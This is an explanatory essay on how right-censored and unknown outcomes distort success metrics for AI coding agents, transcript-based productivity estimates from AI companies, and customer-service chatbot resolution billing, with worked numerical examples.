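Readers also can't check much of the reasoning behind it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

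## Code changes by AI agents that are still open on the day of counting

METR's trials depended on which tasks developers submitted and what they reported about them. Code changes by AI agents leave a public record instead. An agent such as OpenAI's Codex or GitHub's Copilot edits a copy of a project's code and opens a pull request on GitHub, the website that hosts the project. The request stays open until a maintainer merges it or someone closes it without merging.

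Researchers often judge agents by their merge rate, the share of their pull requests that get merged. A pull request that is still open on the day of counting is right-censored, meaning that its final outcome is not yet known. How a study counts open pull requests can change which of two agents has the higher merge rate.

### Merge rates in the AIDev dataset

Many studies of agents' pull requests use the same dataset, which Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026) describe in *AIDev*. It holds 932,791 pull requests from five agents, with a cut-off of 1 August 2025. Researchers mostly work with a subset of 33,596 requests from 2,807 projects with more than 100 GitHub stars. These requests date from 24 December 2024 to 30 July 2025, according to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026). If the dataset records each request's status as of the cut-off, maintainers had more than seven months to decide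 on the oldest requests and two days for the newest.

Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, found that 71.5% of the 33,596 requests had merged, 21.6% had closed without merging and 6.9% were still open. They kept the open requests in the total, which gave merge rates of 82.6% for Codex, 53.8% for Devin (an agent that takes on whole tasks) and 43.0% for Copilot. Counts in Kraishan (2026), *Not All Agents Are Equal*, give merge rates of 65.2% for Cursor and 59.0% for Claude Code.

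Other researchers drop the open requests. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) excludes them as "still under development", and *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) keeps only requests with an explicit decision. Applying this rule to the whole subset would raise the merge rate from 71.5% to 76.8%.

The rise is much larger for some agents than for others. Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, counted how many of the subset's 8,106 bug-fixing requests were in each of the three states. The last two columns of this table follow from their counts.

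| Agent | Bug-fix requests | Still open | Merged, of all | Merged, of decided | Possible final merge rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 4,338 | 4.2% | 81.6% | 85.2% | 81.6% to 85.8% |
| Cursor | 411 | 11.2% | 68.4% | 77.0% | 68.4% to 79.6% |
| Claude Code | 115 | 20.9% | 57.4% | 72.5% | 57.4% to 78.3% |
| Devin | 1,249 | 3.0% | 42.9% | 44.3% | 42.9% to 46.0% |
| Copilot | 1,993 | 21.8% | 42.4% | 54.2% | 42.4% to 64.2% |

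Copilot and Devin have the same merge rate when the evaluator counts every request, but Copilot is ten points ahead when she excludes the open ones. The final column gives worst-case bounds, which assume that either none or all of the open requests eventually merge. Copilot's range contains Devin's, so she can't tell from these counts which agent's fixes maintainers accept more often.

Counting only accepted and rejected requests reverses the order of Devin and Copilot in an earlier snapshot, which Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) took on 22 June 2025 for *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*. The snapshot covers projects with at least 500 stars. Maintainers had accepted 48.9% of Devin's requests and 38.2% of Copilot's, and had rejected 48.4% of Devin's and 32.1% of Copilot's. The remaining 2.7% of Devin's requests and 29.7% of Copilot's were presumably still open. Without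 them, the acceptance rate is 54% for Copilot and 50% for Devin.

*Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) also ranks Copilot first, at 68.0% against 61.6% for Devin. The study included only closed requests from projects with certain licences, and only if someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on them. These filters removed many closed requests as well as the open ones, so excluding open requests may explain only part of the reversal.

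### Ten requests and four merge rates

An invented set of ten requests shows what each rule measures. Days are counted from each request's own opening date. Three requests merge on day 1 and two close on day 2. Two are last seen open on day 3, because they opened three days before the count. Two merge on day 6, and the last closes on day 8.

Five of the ten requests have merged. The merge rate is 50% if the two open requests count as failures, and 5 ÷ 8 = 62.5% if only the eight requests with a decision are counted.

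The Kaplan-Meier estimate, the standard tool for right-censored data, uses the number of days each case was observed, which neither rule does. Each time events happen, it multiplies the estimated share of cases that have not yet had the event by 1 − *d*/*n*, where *d* is the number of events and *n* is the number of cases under observation just beforehand. A censored case counts in *n* until the evaluator can no longer observe it.

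Suppose the evaluator takes merging as the event and treats closed requests as censored, just like the open ones:

- On day 1, three of ten requests merge, so the unmerged share is 7/10.
- The two closures on day 2 and the two open requests on day 3 leave the calculation without changing that share.
- On day 6, two of the remaining three merge, which multiplies the share by 1/3.
- The closure on day 8 changes nothing.

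The unmerged share is 7/10 × 1/3 = 23.3%, so the estimated merge rate is 76.7%.

This can't be the share of the ten that will merge, because even if both open requests merged, the total would be seven of ten, or 70%. If we apply the same method with closing as the event and merged requests censored, the share not yet closed is 5/7 after day 2 and zero after day 8. The estimates would then be that 76.7% of requests merge and 100% close, which is impossible.

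Closing a request without merging it is a competing event, because it prevents the merge from happening (except for the few requests that someone reopens). It is therefore a mistake to treat a closed request like an open one, which may still merge after the day of counting.

The cumulative incidence is the share of cases that have had one particular event by a given day, allowing for the other possible events. To estimate it for merges, the evaluator tracks the share of requests still undecided, which falls with each merge or closure. At each merge, she multiplies this share by the fraction of open requests that merge and adds the result to a running total.

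| Day | Open beforehand | What happens | Added to merged share | Undecided share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 merge | 1 × 3/10 = 30% | 70% |
| 2 | 7 | 2 close | 0 | 70% × 5/7 = 50% |
| 3 | 5 | 2 last seen open | 0 | 50% |
| 6 | 3 | 2 merge | 50% × 2/3 = 33.3% | 16.7% |
| 8 | 1 | 1 closes | 0 | 0% |

The merged share is 63.3%. The same steps for closures give 20% on day 2 and 16.7% on day 8, for a total of 36.7%. The two shares now add up to 100%.

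The difference can also be shown by giving each request a weight of 1 and dividing the weight of any censored request equally among those still open. Cumulative incidence divides the weight of the two requests last seen on day 3 among the three that remain, so each of those counts as 1⅔ requests. The merged total is 3 + 2 × 1⅔ = 6⅓ out of ten. Kaplan-Meier also redistributes the weight of the two closed requests, so each of the last three counts as 2⅓ and the merged total rises to 7⅔.

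| Rule | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Merged over all | 50% | What share had merged by the day of counting? |
| Merged over decided | 62.5% | Among requests with a decision, what share merged? |
| Cumulative incidence | 63.3% | What share merges within eight days of opening? |
| Kaplan-Meier, closures censored | 76.7% | What share would merge within eight days if nobody could close a request? |

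*On treating right-censoring events like treatments* (Wen, Sarvet and Young, 2025) distinguishes estimands that suppose the events that end observation never happen from estimands that leave those events in place. The last row is of the first kind. It also assumes that the closed requests, had they not been closed, would have merged at the same pace as those that stayed open, which is doubtful when a maintainer closed them because the code was wrong.

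Pull requests closed without merging can be treated as censored when the aim is to estimate how fast open requests merge. *Prompt Quality and Pull Request Outcomes* (2026), which examines development with the help of language models, fits separate models for the rates of merging and closing. Calculating the share of all requests that merge from the merging rate alone is an error, because that share also depends on the closing rate.

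The 62.5% and 63.3% are close only by coincidence. Suppose maintainers merge 50 of 100 requests within an hour and close the other 50 without merging them after four days. An evaluator who counts on day 2 sees 50 merged requests and no closed ones, so the merged share of decided requests is 100%. If the maintainers had closed the first 50 and merged the rest later, that share would be 0% on day 2.

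In the June 2025 snapshot, Devin's median accepted request took 2.2 hours and its median rejected one took 93.9 hours. Copilot's rejections came faster than its acceptances, with medians of 4.6 and 17.2 hours. Among recently opened requests, dropping the ones still open therefore tends to make Devin's acceptance rate look too high and Copilot's too low. These medians leave out requests that were still undecided in June, so the true waits are probably longer.

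### Are the open requests like the others?

Cumulative incidence still assumes that the two requests last seen on day 3 had the same prospects as the three others that were open after that day. Kubota, Takahashi and Saito (2026) state the general condition in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Survival Outcomes Under Censoring*: among cases with the same recorded traits, the time of censoring must be unrelated to the time of the event. Censoring that doesn't meet this condition is called informative.

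Difficult changes take longer to be merged or closed, so the requests still open on any given day include more than their share of them, and dropping those requests biases the merge rate. *Prompt Quality and Pull Request Outcomes* found that larger requests both merged and closed more slowly. In *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, Soualhi and Suleiman (2026) compared agents' requests that changed only a program with similar ones that also changed the files used to build and run it. The second group took 3.24 times as long to merge.

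Cumulative incidence partly deals with this, because it compares an open request only with others that were still open at the same age. When observation of all requests stops on the same calendar date, how long the evaluator can follow a request depends only on when it opened, not on its difficulty. The comparison becomes less reliable if difficulty changes over time. Developers may give agents harder work as they come to trust them, in which case the newest requests would also be the hardest, and older requests would be a poor guide to their outcomes.

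Newer agents cause a similar problem. In *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, Devin's requests start on 24 December 2024 and Copilot's on 19 May 2025. A single curve for all agents would be based mostly on Devin's requests after the first ten weeks, so Devin's late merges and closures would be used to estimate the outcomes of Copilot's open requests. Separate curves for each agent avoid this, although an agent's own model may also have changed between January and July. The age of Copilot's requests only partly explains why so many were open. Codex launched in the same week of May, but only 4.2% of its bug fixes were still open, because the median time to a decision on a Codex request was less than an hour.

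When Kraishan went back to GitHub for later data on 30,721 requests, 991 were unavailable because someone had deleted the request or its project, or because of a legal block. Maintainers probably treat requests differently when their project is shutting down.

Whether a request is closed depends partly on the project's own rules. Alam and colleagues read 326 closed bug fixes and found that 22% had closed because another request had already solved the problem. Of the 50 Devin closures in the sample, 27 were for inactivity, meaning the project's software closed them automatically after a set period. The same requests would count as open in a project without such software. Only 2 of the 148 Copilot closures were for inactivity, so some of the difference in open requests between the two agents may come from whether the projects they worked in close inactive requests automatically.

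A fixed follow-up window avoids most of these assumptions. All ten invented requests were observed for three days and three merged in that time, so the three-day merge rate is 30%, whatever happens to the open ones. Screening trials count cancers within a fixed period for the same reason. However, this rate does not show how many requests eventually merge, and a short window favours agents whose requests get quick decisions.

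Soualhi and Suleiman took pull requests from June and July 2025 and counted merges up to 31 August, which gave every request at least 31 days to merge. They report that more than 98% of requests in both datasets merged within 30 days. But their sample contains only merged requests, so we can't use this figure to work out how many others were still open. They also dropped 18.7% of the AIDev requests because the lists of changed files were missing. Nearly all of these came from Claude Code, which lost 94.5% of its requests. They attribute this to GitHub's limits on the data it supplies for very large requests, so the few Claude Code requests that remain are unlikely to be typical of that agent.

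### What a merge leaves unknown

Merged code has been accepted, but not necessarily checked. Soualhi and Suleiman found that 43% to 56% of the agents' requests that changed both kinds of file were merged without outside review, in a median time of under 31 minutes.

Developers sometimes revert a merged change, meaning they undo it later. Kraishan looked for reverts in the 90 days after each merge and found them for 6.1% of Codex requests, 12.5% of Copilot's and 14.5% of Devin's, against 11.5% of requests by people. The search relied on the messages attached to later changes to one file per request, so some of these reverts may have undone other work. It also missed code that developers rewrote without saying so. The Codex requests came from many more projects than the requests by people, which may explain part of the difference.

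Only merged requests can be reverted, so these revert rates don't cover requests that never merged. An agent may have a low revert rate because maintainers turned down most of its work and filtered out the bad changes. One remedy is to count a request as a success only if it merged and nobody reverted it within 90 days. If each revert rate holds for all of the agent's merged requests, the success rate is roughly 78% for Codex (0.826 × 0.939), 46% for Devin and 38% for Copilot. This calculation still counts open requests as failures, which lowers Copilot's rate the most.

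Code can also stay in place without doing what its author claimed. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 30 merged changes that agents had written to make software faster. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement, three fell short of it, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. They also managed to run 23 rejected changes, six of which delivered the claimed improvement. Merging and rejection are therefore both imperfect measures of quality, though the samples are small and the researchers selected the two groups differently.

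### How long the merged code lasts

Survival methods can also track code after it is merged. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged requests by agents and people in 215 projects. They counted a line as surviving until someone changed or deleted it, and right-censored lines still untouched on 31 December 2025, after at least five months of follow-up. A changed line wasn't necessarily faulty, since developers also edit code to add features.

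Developers changed agents' lines at a rate 17% lower than human lines in the same project when each request counted equally, but the difference was not statistically significant when each line counted equally. Rahman and colleagues show why the weighting matters with an invented project. One request adds 10,000 lines that someone soon reformats, while 99 others add ten lines each that nobody touches. Developers have changed 91% of the lines, but the code of only 1% of the requests.

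*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, reports 88 versions of the analysis. For agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly Copilot, the choice of method changed the size of the difference but almost never its direction. For Devin, the result depended on the method. Developers appeared to change Devin's code sooner than human code in 15 of 22 versions that treated every line as independent evidence. But one edit often changes many lines in a project at once, and when the analysis allowed for this, only 3 of the 22 still showed the difference, about as many as when the labels were randomly shuffled.

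Competing events also matter when researchers ask why a line changed. If a developer deletes a line to make room for a new feature, that line can no longer need a bug fix. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, therefore used cumulative incidence to follow code in 182 projects until May 2026. Agents' lines changed at about the same overall rate as human lines, but their rate of corrective changes, such as bug fixes, was 46% higher. Rahman and colleagues applied this design to their own data and also found no significant overall difference, but their result for corrective changes depended on how they identified bug fixes.

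## Judging success and time saved from chat transcripts

A chat transcript usually ends without a recorded outcome, whereas a pull request has a recorded status even while it is open. The transcript shows what the user asked and what the AI replied, but rarely whether the user checked, corrected, used or discarded the reply. AI companies hold huge numbers of transcripts, and some now use AI models to estimate from the text how much time a conversation saved and whether it succeeded. This is a form of imputation, because the estimate stands in for an outcome that nobody observed.

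### How Anthropic estimated the time saved

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) covers 100,000 conversations from Claude.ai, the company's chatbot. For each transcript, the researchers had Claude estimate how many hours a competent professional with the right skills, background information and tools would need to do the same work without AI. They also had Claude estimate how many minutes the user had spent, considering the messages, realistic reading and typing speeds, and time for reviewing the answers.

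The times with and without AI are both estimates, because nobody timed the users or did the tasks by hand. The share of time saved is 1 − (time with AI ÷ time without AI). At the extreme, Claude estimated that some curriculum-writing tasks would take 4.5 hours by hand and took 11 minutes with AI, a saving of 96%. The average task would have taken about 1.4 hours without AI, and the average saving was about 80%.

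Anthropic checked whether the estimates were stable by rewording the prompt and running each version on 1,800 conversations. The answers correlated at 0.89 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement. To check accuracy, it had Claude estimate the length of 1,000 software tasks for which developers had logged their actual hours. Claude's estimates correlated with the logged times at 0.46, compared with 0.67 for the developers' own forecasts, which means Claude's estimates account for about 21% of the variation in task length and the developers' for about 45%. Claude saw only a title and a description of each task, which is less than a transcript provides. It tended to overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones.

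This check covers only the time tasks take without AI, and only for software tasks. The estimated time saved depends just as much on Claude's estimates of how long users spent in the chat, but Anthropic had no recorded times to compare with those estimates.

### From one conversation to the whole economy

Anthropic then scaled up the savings in four steps:

1. It matched the conversations to tasks in O*NET, a US database of occupations and the work they involve, and took the median times for each task.
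2. It took the logarithm of the time without AI divided by the time with AI. For an 80% saving the ratio is 5 and its logarithm is 1.61. Tasks that didn't appear in the sample counted as zero.
3. It weighted each task by the share of working time the occupation spends on it, which Claude also estimated, and by the occupation's share of all US wages.
4. It spread the total over ten years, on the assumption that the whole economy would adopt AI in that time.

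The result is an extra 1.8 percentage points of labour productivity growth a year. Over ten years this adds up to about 0.18 on the logarithmic scale, and 0.18 ÷ 1.61 is about 11%. The estimate is therefore the same as if AI saved 80% of the time on about 11% of all paid work and none on the rest.

Anthropic describes this as an exercise, not a forecast. Scoring unseen tasks as zero and assuming that AI stays as capable as it was in 2025 are both cautious choices, but assuming universal adoption is generous.

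### Checking, correcting and failing

The estimate leaves out most work done after the chat. The prompt asked Claude to allow for time spent carrying out suggestions elsewhere, but a transcript doesn't record that time. Anthropic acknowledges that users may have to refine an answer or return to it in later sessions, and that counting this work would reduce the estimated savings. It also notes that randomised trials have typically found smaller savings, such as 56%, 26% and 14%, and in some cases a loss.

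*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their Claude agents produced. If they don't read it all, some of the time they appear to save is time they didn't spend checking.

For the January edition of its Economic Index, a recurring report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) also had Claude judge whether each task had succeeded. The data were a million Claude.ai conversations and a million transcripts from the programming interface that businesses use, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. Including the success rates lowered the 1.8 points to 1.2 for Claude.ai and 1.0 for the programming interface, where the tasks were harder, as a summary of the *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026) reports. These are cuts of 33% and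 44%, so the headline's "in half" fairly describes only the second.

In the *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026), failures were more common on complex work, where the apparent time savings were also largest. Claude worked 12 times as fast as a person on tasks that need a college education and 9 times as fast on tasks at high-school level, but it succeeded only 66% of the time on the college-level tasks.

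An invented example shows how the estimate depends on how failures and later checking are counted. Three tasks each take 18 minutes in a chat and would take 90 minutes by hand. Two of the answers are good, and the third is useless. The last column scales Anthropic's 1.8 points by the average logarithm, as if all work followed the same pattern.

| Counting rule | Total time with AI | Time saved | Growth per year |
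|---|---|---|---|
| All three succeed | 54 minutes | 80% | 1.8 points |
| The failure saves nothing | 126 minutes | 53% | 1.2 points |
| The user also loses the 18 minutes spent on the failure | 144 minutes | 47% | 1.1 points |
| The user also spends 20 minutes checking each answer | 204 minutes | 24% | 0.5 points |

Judging success solves only part of the problem. In this example, spending 20 minutes checking each task lowers the estimated time saved about as much as a failure rate of one in three.

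The judgements of success can also be wrong. Suppose the model labels 67% of conversations as successes. It recognises 95% of the real successes, but it also passes 30% of the failures, because those users left without complaining. If the true success rate is *p*, then

0.67 = 0.95*p* + 0.30(1 − *p*),

which gives *p* = 57%. The growth estimate would fall from 1.2 points to 1.0. To make this correction, an evaluator needs both error rates, and she can learn them only by finding out what happened to some of the users.

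Free Press Journal's *AI Adoption Soars as Anthropic Report Highlights Productivity Gains* (2026) describes a June report from Anthropic in which 93% of Claude conversations produced useful outcomes. This figure is hard to compare with January's 66%, because the January figure covers only college-level tasks and an answer can be useful without completing the task.

Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that more experienced users were more likely to get successful responses, and linked this to habits they had developed. Attrition could also contribute to this pattern. Suppose half of all new users succeed 80% of the time and half succeed 40% of the time, for an average of 60%. If half of the less successful group stops using Claude, the average among those who remain rises to 67%, even though no individual user has improved.

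### What METR did with abandoned work

METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) has more explicit rules for failure. It covers 5,305 transcripts from January 2026, in which seven of METR's technical staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. METR estimated the time spent with AI by counting the ten-minute periods in which a person typed at least one message. It counted each period once, however many agents the person was running, which avoids the double counting that complicated its late-2025 trial. A model then estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful output by hand.

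Under METR's instructions, work that a person rejected or dropped for something else counted as zero hours of work by hand, but the time the person had spent on it stayed in the total. Suppose someone spends an hour with an agent on each of two tasks that would take five hours each by hand, finishes one and abandons the other. METR's rule gives a speed-up of 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5 times. The speed-up would be 5 times if the abandoned task were left out of both totals (5 ÷ 1) or mistaken for a success (10 ÷ 2).

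METR found that the model tended to make this last mistake when a person quit a session without explicitly disapproving. Silence after a customer-service chat is ambiguous in the same way. The model also read each transcript separately, so if a session failed and the person tried again in a new one, it could count the same work twice.

The estimated speed-ups ranged from about 1.5 times to 13 times across the seven people. METR treats each person's figure as a soft upper bound on how much AI raised their productivity. On 34 test cases, the model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of human estimates, and most were higher. Several staff members estimated their own speed-up for a few days, and all their figures were below the transcript estimate.

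Some of the work would also not have been done without AI. METR asked one person about eight pull requests, and they said they would otherwise have skipped the equivalent of 3.5 of them. That skipped work made up about 47% of the estimated hours needed to do all eight by hand.

### Which tasks reach a transcript

The case for using transcripts is strongest where trials have become difficult to run. METR began its study because experiments that require people to work without AI were becoming more expensive. Transcripts already exist, they cover real work in many occupations, and nobody has to give up AI to produce them. A company can analyze 100,000 transcripts, far more than the tasks in METR's two trials.

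People mostly use AI for tasks where they expect it to help. METR's late-2025 trial was missing some of the tasks that suited AI best. Transcripts have the opposite problem, because they contain only the tasks people gave to AI. METR gives the example of a researcher who codes with AI for four hours at four times the normal speed and spends another four hours in meetings. The day's output would have taken 4 × 4 + 4 = 20 hours without AI, so the overall speed-up is 20 ÷ 8 = 2.5 times.

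The median conversation in Anthropic's transcript study had an estimated time saving of 84%, but surveys suggest that savings this large are not typical. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, asked about tasks that suit AI well. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% reported a saving of at least 75% on such tasks, compared with 59% of Anthropic's own staff. People's impressions are also weak evidence, as METR's early-2025 trial showed.

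### OpenAI's 46%

Researchers can also use transcripts of agents at work to measure how often the agents succeed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, examines how coding agents are speeding up its own research. Of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI estimates that agents completed 46% without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimated rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

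An earlier report from September, also called *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), describes the method in more detail. An AI classifier labelled task outcomes, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. The success rates cover only tasks for which the classifier could find a definite outcome. OpenAI did not define when a task ends or explain how the classifier treated tasks that researchers abandoned or redirected.

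If a researcher redirects an agent and it then succeeds, the task can count as a success in the September figures. It shouldn't count towards the 46%, which covers only tasks completed without intervention. OpenAI reported in September that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one intervention, so the unaided success rate for tasks of that length was less than half the overall rate.

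An abandoned task can easily end without a definite outcome. Leaving out uncertain cases makes the success rate too high if researchers tend to abandon poor work without comment, and too low if they tend to take a good result and move on. The Rundown AI, a technology newsletter, points out that the exclusion limits how broadly readers can interpret the September results.

OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, and neither EconoTimes nor The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports how it treated uncertain outcomes there. If it left them out again, the size of the possible error depends on their share, *u*. The success rate over all tasks in October would lie between 0.46(1 − *u*) and 0.46(1 − *u*) + *u*. With *u* at 10%, this is 41% to 51%, and the same calculation for March gives 21% to 31%. The two ranges meet when

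0.23(1 − *u*) + *u* = 0.46(1 − *u*),

which gives *u* = 19%. If fewer than 19% of tasks were uncertain in each month, the success rate rose whatever their outcomes were.

Even a real rise in the success rate may not mean that the agents improved, because researchers may have changed what they delegate. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. If researchers moved a fifth of their delegated tasks from the second kind to the first, the overall success rate would rise by 0.2 × (79 − 25), or about 11 percentage points, with no change in the agents. OpenAI cautions that its figures don't isolate changes in capability.

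Definitions also differ between companies. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The figure weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. It isn't comparable to OpenAI's 46%, which is a success rate on tasks that researchers had already chosen to delegate.

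### An evaluation that bounds its unknown outcomes

In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian (2026) keeps unknown outcomes separate from failures. Part of the study tests AI agents on simulated banking tasks in which another model plays the customer. It compares three safeguards on actions that would change the bank's records. The first uses only basic structural checks. The other two also require approval from a model, which writes out its decision in one and picks from fixed categories in the other.

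Of 1,080 scheduled runs, 47 had no usable outcome. Khatchadourian counted a run as a failure if the model reached its output limit without producing anything usable, and as unknown if a communication error or another kind of malformed response ended the run. The main comparison had 270 runs for each safeguard, and the last two columns are calculated from its counts.

| Safeguard | Successes | Failures | Unknown | Success rate without unknowns | Possible success rate |
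|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic checks | 121 | 139 | 10 | 46.5% | 44.8% to 48.5% |
| Written decision | 81 | 182 | 7 | 30.8% | 30.0% to 32.6% |
| Fixed categories | 70 | 193 | 7 | 26.6% | 25.9% to 28.5% |

The ranges in the final column don't overlap, so the safeguards rank in the same order whatever happened in the unknown runs. The task completion rate was between 1.5 and 6.7 percentage points lower with approval by fixed categories than with approval by written decision.

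Khatchadourian also did a complete-case analysis of the 77 tasks, out of 90, on which every run with either kind of approval had a known outcome. The difference was 3.0 points, with a 95% interval from 7.8 points fewer completed tasks to 1.7 points more. This interval includes zero and the worst-case bounds don't, but the two results are compatible because the bounds cover what the missing outcomes could change in these runs, while the interval reflects how much the result might vary with a different sample of tasks. Khatchadourian had planned a formal test that required complete outcomes, and treats the comparison as descriptive because some were missing.

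In a smaller comparison, the agents had to find the relevant bank documents by keyword search. The outcomes of 21 of the 180 runs were unknown, 18 of them because a request to the model exceeded a size limit. Dropping those 18 would remove the runs with the longest requests, so the censoring is probably informative. Written decisions succeeded in 8 to 11 of 60 runs and fixed categories in 9 to 14, so it is unknown which succeeded more often.

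Khatchadourian could calculate these bounds because the study recorded every scheduled run. OpenAI could do the same for its research tasks by publishing how many had uncertain outcomes.

*DFAH-Bench* also shows why stable answers, like those Anthropic got from its reworded prompts, are weak evidence of accuracy. Khatchadourian gave both approving models 108 invented situations, each with a known correct decision, three times each. The fixed-category model gave its most common answer 98.7% of the time on average, but only 54.5% of its decisions were correct. The model that wrote out its decisions was less consistent, at 93.1%, but was correct 82.6% of the time.

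## Customer service chatbots that count silence as a solved problem

OpenAI's September figures left out tasks without a definite outcome. A company that sells customer service chatbots would lose much of its data by doing the same, because customers often leave a chat without indicating whether it helped. Intercom and Zendesk, two such companies, count some of these chats as solved. Both also charge businesses for each solved problem, so the counting rule affects the bill as well as the reported success rate.

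### Confirmed and assumed resolutions

In *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Intercom's help page on billing for its chatbot, Fin, Sher distinguishes two kinds of resolution. In a confirmed resolution, the customer responds to Fin's last answer with something like "Ok thanks". In an assumed resolution, the customer leaves without asking for more help. Intercom charges the business $0.99 for either kind, at most once per conversation.

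Intercom's *Fin pricing*, a page for businesses that run Fin inside another company's help-desk software, sets a 24-hour wait after Fin's last answer before a customer's silence counts as a resolution. If the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom deducts the charge, even in a later billing period. An assumed resolution is therefore right-censored, since a complaint may still come. But the correction works only if the customer reopens the same conversation.

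If Fin's last message was a clarifying question and the customer never replies, Intercom treats the conversation as abandoned and charges nothing. For example, if a customer asks why a payment failed and leaves when Fin asks which card she used, the business pays nothing, but if she leaves after Fin gives her a wrong explanation, it pays $0.99. Intercom confirms that it charges when a frustrated customer leaves after an answer, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a person.

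Intercom normally doesn't charge when a customer asks for a person, but Sher describes an exception. A business can set Fin to collect details before it hands a customer over. If the customer asks for a person and then stops replying without giving the details, Intercom still counts a resolution. This is hard to defend as a measure of success, because the customer's last known request was for more help.

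Intercom also charges if an employee of the business joins the chat after Fin has answered but before the customer has asked for help. In *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*, a post on Intercom's forum, bosbeest (2025) objects to paying for chats in which staff stepped in because Fin's answer was wrong. The poster's company supplies photography equipment to places such as theme parks, where a fault means a growing queue of visitors. According to the poster, Intercom wanted to stop businesses from avoiding the fee by interrupting correct answers. That worry is reasonable, but the rule counts the chat as a success for Fin even when staff had to correct its answer.

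### Zendesk's second check

Under rules it introduced on 18 May 2026, Zendesk waits longer, for 72 hours without a follow-up, and then has a language model read the conversation and judge whether the chatbot satisfactorily resolved the request. If the conversation passes, Zendesk calls it a verified resolution and counts it against the business's paid allowance. If it fails, Zendesk calls it a contained resolution and doesn't charge.

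| After the chatbot's answer | Intercom | Zendesk |
|---|---|---|
| The customer is silent and the answer looks good | Charges | Charges |
| The customer is silent and the answer looks poor | Charges | Does not charge |
| The customer asks for a person and gets one | Does not charge | Does not charge |

Zendesk's check should catch chats in which the answer plainly missed the question. As with other judgements of success from a transcript, though, the model has no way to verify whether the customer's refund arrived.

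Zendesk's reported success rate counts more conversations than Zendesk bills for. According to Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026), the automated resolution rate used to include only verified resolutions but now also includes contained ones. Suppose a chatbot handles 1,000 conversations, of which 300 are verified, 200 are contained, and 500 go to a person or involve only small talk. The rate would be 30% under the old formula and 50% under the new one, which adds the 200 contained conversations even though they did not pass the model's check.

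### How a resolution rate rose from 33% to 50%

Intercom also changed the denominator of its reported resolution rate in 2026. The old rate divided Fin's resolutions by all conversations in which Fin was active. The new one leaves out conversations in which Fin had no opportunity to answer, such as when a business has told Fin to pass a topic to staff or a customer writes only "Hi".

Sher's *Update to Fin performance metrics* gives the example of a business with 1,000 conversations in a month. Fin was active in 750 of them, had the opportunity to answer in 500, and resolved 250.

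| Measure | Old definition | New definition |
|---|---|---|
| Involvement rate | 750 ÷ 1,000 = 75% | 500 ÷ 1,000 = 50% |
| Resolution rate | 250 ÷ 750 = 33% | 250 ÷ 500 = 50% |
| Automation rate | 250 ÷ 1,000 = 25% | 250 ÷ 1,000 = 25% |

The automation rate is the involvement rate multiplied by the resolution rate. Shrinking the resolution rate's denominator raises that rate and lowers the involvement rate by the same factor, so the automation rate doesn't change. Intercom's bill doesn't change either, because it depends on the 250 resolutions.

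The new resolution rate is the better measure of Fin's answers, since a chatbot can't resolve a question it is set to pass on. But a business can now raise the rate by having Fin pass on more of the hard conversations. If the business in the example does this with another 100 conversations, the hardest of the 500, it removes a group in which Fin would have resolved only 10. Fin then resolves 240 of 400, so the resolution rate rises to 60% while the automation rate falls to 24%.

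Intercom's existing customers received the new definition in the first week of July 2026, but their custom reports still use the old one. Two reports from the same business could therefore show Fin resolution rates of 33% and 50% for the same month.

Both definitions count all 250 resolutions, and Intercom's example doesn't split them into confirmed and assumed. Suppose 100 customers confirmed that Fin had helped and 150 went silent. Fin's resolution rate is then 20% (100 of 500 conversations) if it solved none of the silent customers' problems, and 50% if it solved them all. These are the worst-case bounds if we believe everyone who confirmed. The change of denominator doesn't affect the automation rate, but that rate still depends on how many silent customers Fin helped, and lies between 10% and 25%.

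### What silence can mean

Counting silence as failure is no safer than counting it as success. The same ambiguity arose with search engines before chatbots. Someone who searches and clicks on nothing may have found the results useless, or may have looked up tomorrow's weather, read the forecast at the top of the results page and left satisfied. Search researchers call the second case *good abandonment*. If clicks are the measure of success, a search engine that starts showing forecasts on the results page appears to get worse, because fewer people need to click.

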